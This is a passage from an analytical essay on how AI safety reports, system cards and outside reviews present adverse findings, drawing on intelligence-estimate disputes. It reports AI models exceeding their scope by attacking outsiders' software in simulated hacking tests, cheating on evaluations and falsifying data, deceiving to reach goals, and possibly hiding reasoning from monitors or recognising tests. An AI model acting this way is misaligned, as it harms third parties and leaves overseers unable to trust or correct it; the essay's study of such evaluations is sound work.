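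Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee had made a similar criticism in a report that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released later that month. They argued that the reference contradicted officials' assurances that the dossier had played no part in the assessment. Brennan and James Clapper, who had been Director of National Intelligence in 2016, replied in the New York Times that the agencies had not used the dossier as a source or considered it in their analysis, and that the summary accompanied only the most highly classified version. The Senate committee had interviewed people involved in the work and also concluded, in 2020, that the dossier was not used in the analysis.

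These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Senate committee asked how the analysts reached their judgment, and its interviews are good evidence that they did so without relying on Steele's reporting. The CIA's reviewers considered what the finished page conveyed. Readers normally take four bullet points under a judgment as four reasons to believe it, and the warning that one of them was not a reason was in the annex. The drafters may have been honest about their method and still laid out the page badly.

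The attachment also affected people who never saw the classified version. On January 10, 2017, CNN reported that intelligence chiefs had presented a summary of the allegations to Obama and Trump, and BuzzFeed published the dossier itself the same day. Journalists had known about Steele's reports for months, but most had not published the allegations because they could not confirm them. The intelligence chiefs' decision to include a summary was news, even though it did not confirm the allegations.

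Unlike the Pentagon briefing, the annex stated how its contents related to the official conclusions. That statement did less to prevent confusion with those conclusions because the main text referred to the allegations in a place where readers expected evidence.

### What a product has to state

Readers first need to know who wrote the analysis and whether they speak for the responsible body. They cannot learn this from the label "Draft", and an agency's or department's name on the cover may mislead them. The authors should also state whether they were asked for a critique, a worst case or a best estimate, and whether they believe their conclusion.

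They should then give the official judgment on the same question, or state that there isn't one, and identify the important points on which they know the responsible body disagrees. This duty is narrower than the one Feith's successors feared, because it covers only disagreements the authors already know about. It also requires less than Gimble wanted, since he thought the staff should have presented both sides. A sentence on each main objection and a reference to the agencies' paper would have been enough to direct Hadley to the opposing argument.

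The notice that an analysis is unofficial belongs beside the disputed claim as well as on the cover, since people copy single slides and paragraphs. It should be the same for every audience. If officials attach unofficial material to an assessment, they should repeat its status wherever the main text refers to it and keep those references separate from the list of supporting evidence.

All of this would have fitted on one slide in the September 2002 briefing: "Defense Department policy staff prepared this critique at the deputy secretary's request. It is not an intelligence assessment. The CIA and the DIA do not accept that Iraq and al-Qaeda have a mature, symbiotic relationship, and the CIA considers the reporting on the Prague meeting contradictory. A DIA analyst has disputed more than half of the points these slides are based on."

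## Adversarial test results in AI developers' safety reports

Unlike the Pentagon's slides, a system card usually includes evidence against its own main conclusion, but readers can still misjudge that evidence. A result such as "The attack worked in 12 per cent of runs" means little unless readers know who the testers were, which version of the system they attacked, which safeguards were on and how many attempts they made.

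### From a test to a release decision

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it began releasing the model. OpenAI's own attackers included GPT-Red, an AI model it uses to break other models. Gray Swan, which tests how well AI systems resist attack, tried to get Astra to obey malicious instructions hidden in material it read while working. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, placed Astra in simulated situations where it might misbehave without being tricked or asked to.

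Outside testers often evaluate a version of a model that the public never uses, because the company gives them a snapshot (a copy saved during training) and keeps adjusting the model until shortly before release. Apollo had a near-final snapshot of Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days.

Testers also often switch off safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate systems such as classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity. If an attack fails with everything switched on, testers can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier stopped it. OpenAI therefore ran its jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get round a model's refusals, without the production safeguards. The results measure only the model's refusals and overstate what an attacker could do to the finished product.

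The findings then go to the developer, which writes the card. OpenAI summarised AISI's results under AISI's name in the alignment section. It also wrote a seven-point overview at the front of the card, where most readers will start. The third point is that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the seven points includes AISI's finding that Astra attacked outsiders in a simulation.

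The company decides whether to release the model, but readers may not be able to find out who in the company made that decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, by contrast, a named senior official was responsible for each dissent.

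Sometimes an adverse finding becomes the official conclusion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, the highest level in its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal test results and expert assessments, and the September card confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. The testers' best results were the right basis for that decision because OpenAI needed to know the most the model could do, but they are a poor basis for deciding how it usually behaves.

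### How the number of attempts changes the result

Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 14 per cent after 15 attempts, passes 50 per cent at the 69th, and reaches about 99.3 per cent after 500.

If a safeguard fails on 1 per cent of adversarial attempts, a tester who makes 500 attempts should expect about five successes. She can report that she broke the safeguard and the developer can report that it held 99 per cent of the time, and both will be telling the truth. Her result shows what a persistent attacker can achieve, while the developer's gives the odds for one attempt of the same kind. Neither result measures how likely an ordinary user is to see the failure, because ordinary users do not send the tester's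 prompts.

A clean result also depends on the number of attempts. If 500 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, because at that rate all 500 would fail about one time in twenty. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

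Real attempts are rarely independent. If one prompt in a hundred always works and the others never do, sending a single randomly chosen prompt 500 times still gives only a 1 per cent chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than the formula predicts. OpenAI used such attackers in some tests, and counted the model as successful at *n* attempts only if it resisted all of them.

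Two figures in the Astra card can seem to conflict for the same reason. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of hidden-instruction attacks in its internal tests. Gray Swan, using 1,810 selected attacks, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal figure is an average per query, while Gray Swan's allows 15 attempts, and the tests used different attacks. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of only about 0.6 per cent per attempt would produce Gray Swan's figure.

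To estimate how a model ordinarily behaves, a developer has to start from ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's lower rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers'.

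### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI designed its Astra test after an accident in its own testing. In July 2026, it was running seven models through practice hacking exercises when some of them acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. According to OpenAI, AISI had turned on live internet access, turned off the classifiers, and not explicitly told the models how they could use the internet. By Longpre and colleagues' definitions, this was an incident, not just a flaw.

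*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI test of whether the model would try to put malicious code into an outsider's software to reach its target. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by mistake. It replaced the internet with a simulation run by other AI models. Astra attempted such an attack in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

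AISI had turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, which it thought would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. It had also asked for scenarios likely to elicit it, so the 29 per cent figure does not show how often Astra would attack a third party in hacking exercises generally or across all tasks. But some runs ended before the model had finished, so more time might have raised the rate in this test.

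The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often Astra completed the attack. The original instructions listed the networks that Astra could attack and did not mention the public internet. On the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing, Astra completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. Those four attacks are hard to attribute to ambiguity because the added sentence explicitly prohibited them, though an operator could reasonably find the drop reassuring.

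On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs. An automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the result applies best to agents working unattended.

The researchers' main concern was that Astra might have attacked because it realised the targets were simulated. Its reasoning often mentioned this possibility and sometimes used it as a justification. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and it once concluded that a 64-character string was fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63. The July incident, in which other models did similar things to real targets, is further reason to take the simulation seriously. AISI's test is good evidence that Astra can start such an attack without being asked,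 but weak evidence of how often it would.

The system card reports lower figures for the same kind of test because its tests used an earlier version of the simulation, which had more mistakes for Astra to notice. The rise from 12 to 29 per cent therefore does not mean that the model got worse.

| Test | Tester and setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour in coding | OpenAI; past employee tasks, simulated | 0.063% | 0.135% |
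| Attack on a decoy during very hard hacking problems | OpenAI; cyber safeguards off | 0% | 55.4% |
| Attack on an outsider, system card version | AISI; earlier simulation | 60 of 499 (12%) | Not in the card |
| The same, with internet access more clearly forbidden | AISI; earlier simulation | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | Not in the card |
| Attack on an outsider, September 28 report | AISI; improved simulation, classifiers off | 29% | 6% |

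The decoy test and AISI's test are similar but rank the models in opposite orders. In the decoy test, OpenAI planted a vulnerable server beside a nearly impossible problem, and Astra left the server alone every time. OpenAI had not trained Astra on decoys, though it had penalised cheating in other tasks. It warned that the test provides limited evidence about other situations. Astra may have learned to leave the equipment around a test alone without learning to do the same with strangers' systems on the internet.

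"Better aligned" is too broad a summary of these results. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, summarizes them more accurately. It says that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but that this does not establish that it will respect its limits everywhere. OpenAI concedes this in the body of the card, where fewer people will read it.

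The card also lacks AISI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI published 25 days after the release. OpenAI could hardly have included the final figures on September 3, but the card's change log lists revisions on September 9, 22 and 29, and none of the entries mentions the comparison. Someone who reads only the card learns that AISI saw attacks, but not that it saw more of them from the model OpenAI calls better aligned.

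AISI's headline for its blog post included the words "in simulations". Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), omitted them, although the article explains the simulation and the disabled classifiers near the top. "Told not to" also fits the 4 of 49 runs better than the 29.2 per cent that the article reports, because the original instructions did not mention the internet. Punto Informatico's Italian report, *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, noted the disabled classifiers but wrongly said the clearer instructions indicated that there was no internet connection.

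AISI compared Astra only with earlier OpenAI models, so its September result did not show that Astra was the worst model available. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (November 2026) covered more models in simulated hacking exercises. Most of the models sometimes carried out such attacks, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found so much misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not trust its own measurement of the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task the model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. OpenAI gave METR access before release, on terms that included OpenAI's right to review what METR published.

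Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

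METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The 11.3-hour figure comes closest to measuring honest work, but it may be too low because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on properly. The 270-hour figure partly measures how well Sol can exploit a test, so it is not a reliable measure of the length of project the model can complete. The 71-hour figure does not require deciding what cheating means, but its interval is so wide that it rules out very little.

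METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also found the cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and shared similar incidents and so might catch worse behaviour too. That inference is weaker, since a monitor that catches obvious cheating may miss a model that hides it. METR recognised this problem and wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour.

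The press handled this result fairly well. Transformer put the main caveat in its headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explained that a time horizon does not measure running time, and The Decoder noted that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. R&D World was slightly wrong to write that METR "could not produce a number", since METR produced three and endorsed none. The same article quotes the GPT-5.6 system card, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

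### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Outside testers occasionally go beyond reporting findings and recommend against a release. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it frequently deceived people when deception would help it reach a goal. Because of how often this happened, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version publicly or internally. Anthropic printed the advice in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and released a later version of the model.

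Apollo's advice is much like a dissent in an intelligence estimate, since it was sincere and Anthropic printed it without adopting it. Anthropic also answered the advice, whereas the majority in the 2002 Iraq estimate did not answer the State Department's objections. Anthropic explained that the early snapshot had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and that the company had since largely fixed this. Many of Apollo's tests had told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, so they would have exposed that fault. Apollo itself thought the model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice.

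Unlike a dissenting agency, which has normally seen the final text, Apollo gave its advice on a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic never released to the public. It is therefore wrong to cite it as advice against the model customers used. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but readers had to rely mainly on the company's word that the fix had worked in the released model. Apollo's judgment of the final version would have been much better evidence.

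The Astra card includes a milder reservation from Apollo, which found very little falsification but advised that such low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Apollo had only three days, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra showed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. OpenAI printed the reservation prominently, directly after the good results.

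### Tests by a competitor and by a government

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published their findings that August. Each loosened some of the outer safeguards on its models so the other could test them. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual errors, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

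A competitor has the skill to find faults and an obvious motive to publicise them, which makes Anthropic's praise of o3 more persuasive than OpenAI's own would have been. But each company developed its tests while working on its own models, so it might overlook weaknesses that those models did not have. Neither company could state on the other's behalf whether a model was safe to release.

The tester may also be a government body. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. At first CAISI thought they were useless to attackers, but it then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances,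 a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI is responsible for the finding that the attack worked, but that finding is not a US government verdict that ChatGPT Agent was unsafe. The headline "US government hacks ChatGPT" would be as misleading as "CIA admits". OpenAI reported the result in a post about the benefits of cooperation, so readers learned of it from the company whose product had failed. CAISI also publishes its own conclusions. In a joint preliminary assessment published in July 2026, CAISI and AISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

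### When the worst case is the right number

The 50 per cent success rate of CAISI's attack understates the risk from repeated attempts. An attacker who can try three times has an 87.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent, and one success is enough to take over someone's accounts. The worst case is the right measure when a single success does most of the harm and the attacker can keep trying, or when other people can copy a successful attack, because then only one person needs to find it. The average is more useful for frequent, minor failures, such as overstated claims about finished work, where the total harm grows with the number of errors.

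Even a worst case has to match what an attacker could do. In the example with a 1 per cent success rate, a company that blocks an account after ten attempts reduces the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 99.3 to about 9.6 per cent. If the company allows all 500 attempts but a classifier independently blocks 95 per cent of those that would have succeeded, the chance is about 22 per cent. A reader who knows only that testers succeeded with the safeguards off cannot tell which figure applies.

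The most useful figure from a test depends on the decision it informs. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network and AISI's hardest hacking test, in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gave the fastest time in its headline and the median, about 15 hours, in the text. The fastest time is more useful to a company deciding how quickly its staff must spot an intruder, while the median is better for estimating the usual cost of an attack, which was $168. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent.

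Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) devoted a section to the test's limits. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quoted a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The Centre still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, which is sensible when a break-in could be disastrous and most of the recommended precautions are worth taking anyway.

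TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. This is reassuring for a business worried about an ordinary customer misusing the model, but much less so about someone who steals an unprotected copy or gets past the safeguards. AISI's result is the better guide to those risks.

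## Outside reviews published beside an AI risk report

In a system card, the developer decides where an outside tester's finding appears and how much of it to print. In October 2025, Anthropic instead published a report on whether its models might sabotage the people relying on them together with two critiques, one by a team of its own employees and one by METR. Each critique was a separate document, whereas an agency that dissents from an American intelligence estimate gets a footnote or a few paragraphs in the estimate itself.

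### One report and two reviews

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the post that introduced the three documents, describes the exercise as practice. Anthropic's safety policy would require a written argument of this kind once a model passed a certain level of capability, and the company had decided that Claude Opus 4, the main subject of the report, was below that level. Under the policy, no decision about Opus 4 depended on the outcome, so the pilot cannot show how either side would behave if a bad review could delay a release.

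Anthropic's report (2025) defined "sabotage risk" as the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covers nine ways a model could do this, such as by tampering with safety research, copying itself out of the company's computers or distorting decisions inside a government. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It based much of this conclusion on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

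Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal critique for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that the team had all the information the report's authors had, checked their facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. He said the team disagreed with "some of our framings" but agreed with the conclusion, and he summarized METR's verdict in nearly the same way. Bowman was describing criticism of his own work, and he and his colleagues were a little more forthcoming in their written post, where they acknowledged that both reviews raised doubts about the evidence and argument in places.

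The two favourable verdicts would be stronger evidence if the reviewers had worked separately. METR read a draft of the internal review while preparing its own, and both teams relied on Anthropic's records. But the teams had different advantages. Employees can look around the company for problems that an outsider would not know to ask about. METR's staff did not work for Anthropic, and Bowman said that METR had no financial relationship with it.

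### How METR graded the argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) divides Anthropic's case into 16 claims and presents them in a three-column grid.

Under "adequacy of information", METR asked whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, or had left doubts that it could easily settle by sharing more. Under "analytical rigor", it asked whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether Anthropic was as confident as the evidence allowed. Under "agreement with claim", it asked whether strong evidence supported the claim, either in the report "or from other sources". METR can therefore agree with a claim that the report itself supports poorly.

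METR also graded each criticism by its effect on the report's key conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, or part of one, but leaves the conclusion standing. A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion itself. If a company argued that its model was harmless because it could not work alone for more than an hour, an unclear description of one test might be a minor issue, and testing only a narrow range of tasks might be a significant one. Proof that the model had worked alone for a week would probably be critical.

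METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and "mostly" agreed with the other two. The published review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. In the grid, METR marked claims affected by a significant issue as "Non-critical", which a hurried reader could take to mean unimportant. METR changed the label to "Significant issue(s)" in its 2026 reviews.

### The disagreement about hidden reasoning

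METR's main objection concerned the reasoning that Opus 4 can write out before it answers, which people and automated monitors can read. Anthropic argued that a model would need a strategy to hide a secret motive, and that Opus 4 was very unlikely to devise one without writing any of it down. METR replied that hiding a motive might not take a strategy. Training could have taught the model to leave certain thoughts unwritten, much as a person acts from habit, which METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. The model might also have learned to recognise a test without writing that it had. In that case, its good behaviour in Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

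METR had uncovered part of the evidence for this objection by questioning Anthropic. Anthropic first told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then substantially corrected the safety argument in its report, which now says that training "likely disincentivized" the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning.

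METR could not check everything in this way. It managed to interview only one employee to test Anthropic's written answers, and it could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models.

The objection only slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion. METR still thought it unlikely that Opus 4 was hiding such reasoning, given its limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models.

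Bowman and colleagues responded that the report team "does not endorse every concern raised in the two reviews". They largely agreed with the reviewers and thought more time would have settled some of the remaining disputes. Their statement shows that Anthropic could publish a criticism without adopting it. But the post does not identify the concerns the team rejected, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic disputed METR's main objection or only something smaller, such as METR's complaint that a model's weakness against jailbreaks is very little evidence of its ability to do complex work. Anthropic had been more helpful in May 2025, when it answered Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Opus 4 point by point.

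### What the falling count hides

According to a footnote in METR's published review, an earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 and 3 in the final text. The total fell from 23 to 12, and some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues must have been removed or merged with others.

Much of this was probably because Anthropic improved its report over two months, leaving METR with fewer complaints. METR wrote that the final report dealt with many of the issues it had raised, and the correction about training pressure shows that some of the changes mattered. METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, and the final report includes more on this.

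However, the count would also fall if Anthropic had made a claim vaguer, if METR had changed its mind after a private explanation, or if METR had given up on some smaller points. The footnote does not list the missing issues, so nobody outside the process can tell how many of them Anthropic fixed.

Readers also lose evidence of how good Anthropic's safety arguments are before an outsider corrects them. METR's first list provided that evidence, which matters whenever Anthropic publishes a report that no outsider has reviewed. Readers of intelligence assessments lose the same kind of information when an agency settles an objection by softening a draft.

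Anthropic could reasonably reply that a draft is not a public claim. If a company expects critics to publish every early mistake, it may show them only polished drafts, by which point it is reluctant to change anything. The reviewer can avoid most of this problem by publishing the criticisms it withdrew and its reasons, while keeping the draft private.

### Two reviews of one report

METR went further in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic released a public version before METR had finished. Anthropic wrote in the introduction that some external reviewers "will be" given the redacted text. METR began its official review on February 11 and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. Anthropic sent back a revised report on March 3.

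METR then published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on the February version and a second review with the same title on the March version. Both reviews end with a complete list of the issues METR removed after the revision. METR did the same in May for a different Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research.

| Anthropic report | Issues in METR's earlier review | Issues in its later review | What readers can learn about the removed issues |
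|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 pilot, October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | The totals only |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, February 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | The full text of each |
| Automated research, February 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | The full text of each |

The March list shows which parts of the argument Anthropic had fixed. In the February text, Anthropic argued that dangerous goals would most likely come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. METR objected that they could also come from earlier stages of training. After Anthropic revised the text, METR dropped this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

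The revision did not resolve METR's two main objections. METR still thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave differently in them, and that Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. METR answered "Uncertain" both times to the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. If METR had published only the totals, a reader might have assumed that the fall from 23 issues to 15 included progress on these points.

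METR also marked criticisms that it had dropped because of private information from Anthropic. For example, it had wanted Anthropic to publish a score from a test in which the model tries to misbehave rarely enough to go unnoticed. METR withdrew the complaint after Anthropic told it that the score was low. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of the private information, but they can see which criticisms it affected. Anthropic later addressed this point in its revised report, so METR could remove the entry.

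In its March post, METR (2026) recommended that people read the review of the February version, because it represented METR's view of the report "as originally received". That review also matched the report people could download, since Anthropic had not yet published the March revision.

METR's updated May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), may describe corrections that readers cannot find. It states that METR "did not have any issues" with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but a footnote explains that this assumes Anthropic will correct a misleading description of a staff survey. Anyone who quoted the statement without the footnote would clear Anthropic of a fault that was still in the public report. In both its March and May posts, METR said it expected corrected public reports, not that it had seen them.

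### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

The May review concerned a different danger, that AI could take over research and development and speed up progress in AI or other risky fields beyond what people could manage. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in its May 8 post but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

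Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers. Its automated tests could no longer settle the question, because the model did too well on most of them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

Five of the 16 had originally given a more worrying answer. METR noted in its March reviews that three had thought it likely that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two had thought it already could. Anthropic contacted only these five to discuss their answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question as Anthropic had meant it, and Anthropic counted that missing answer as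 a "no".

Even 16 clear answers would not have shown much, because the least worrying option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would have got the same result whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40 per cent or at 1 per cent. METR also thought the survey's wording might encourage reassuring answers, since the table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted, based on its own experiments with software developers, that people are good at estimating how AI affects their work.

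METR's grades in the updated review make the nature of the dispute unusually clear:

| Step in Anthropic's argument | Analytical rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research, or come very close | Significant issue(s) | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issue(s) | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issue(s) | Agree |

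METR accepted the first and last steps but was unsure about the step connecting them. It pointed out that AI could speed up AI progress enormously without full automation, by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of the research. Showing that Opus 4.6 could not do everything a researcher does would not rule this out.

METR reached the conclusion differently, relying on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic also gave METR some helpful private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. For AI research in particular, the absence of public reports seems to me the weaker part of this case, because companies would probably automate that work internally first.

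A reviewer may dispute a report's conclusion as false or much less certain than claimed, or it may object that the reasons given are not good enough, whatever it thinks of the conclusion. These objections call for different responses. METR thought only that the evidence on Opus 4.6 was poor, so Anthropic needed a better survey and better tests. If METR had thought the model likely to automate research, Anthropic would have needed to consider restricting it.

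A dispute over the evidence for a conclusion can be an important warning even when both sides accept the conclusion. In 2002 the US Energy Department rejected the aluminium tubes as evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, but it agreed with the majority of intelligence agencies that a revival was under way. They were wrong. A policymaker who looked only at whether the department agreed with the other agencies would have missed a good reason to doubt all of them.

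METR's reviews are easy to misreport for the same reason. "METR agrees that Anthropic's model poses very low risk" and "METR finds Anthropic's safety evidence inadequate" would both be accurate headlines, but each would omit half of the finding. METR made misreporting less likely by putting both judgments in one sentence at the end of its summary. The word "Agree" in the grid is less helpful on its own, since readers can't tell from it whether the report or something else persuaded METR.

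The grades for individual issues have a similar limitation. METR found no critical issues in Anthropic's case on automated research, but it wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic had not provided enough. The same flaw in a survey can count as significant or critical depending on what the reviewer has learned elsewhere. If readers compare two reports by their worst grade, they are partly comparing how much the reviewer already knew about each model.

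Anthropic made its argument in February, when the public had only just begun using Opus 4.6, and METR agreed with it in May, after three months of use. METR's agreement is good evidence that the model was not dangerous in this way, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had sufficient grounds for saying so in February. METR had also admitted in its March reviews that it would have been less confident about sabotage if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

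### When there is no public record to rely on

Reviewers will not always have months of public use to make up for a weak report. METR's May review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's next risk report, discusses a "Model 2" that the company had not released. It scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, up from 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. If a model is used only inside the company that built it, a reviewer can learn almost nothing from the absence of public complaints, so the developer's own evidence has to be much better than a survey of 16 people.

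An outside body can also investigate for itself instead of waiting for a developer's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR is responsible for the report's conclusions, so a company that disagreed with them would be the one writing the dissent.

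## Who can approve, redact or withhold an outside AI evaluation

METR needed access to four companies' models and records to write its Frontier Risk Report, and each company could stop it from publishing some of what it learned. An outside evaluation is independent only to the extent that the evaluator controls it. To judge its independence, readers need to know the terms on which the evaluator worked, as well as who the evaluator was.

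### How a company can influence an outsider's report

A company first influences an outside evaluation by controlling access to the model. METR lists 15 evaluations of AI models on its website and describes 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The three without company involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and run, so METR did not need permission to test them. An outsider who wants to test a model that only its developer can run has to wait for the public release or for an invitation.

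The wait can matter. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

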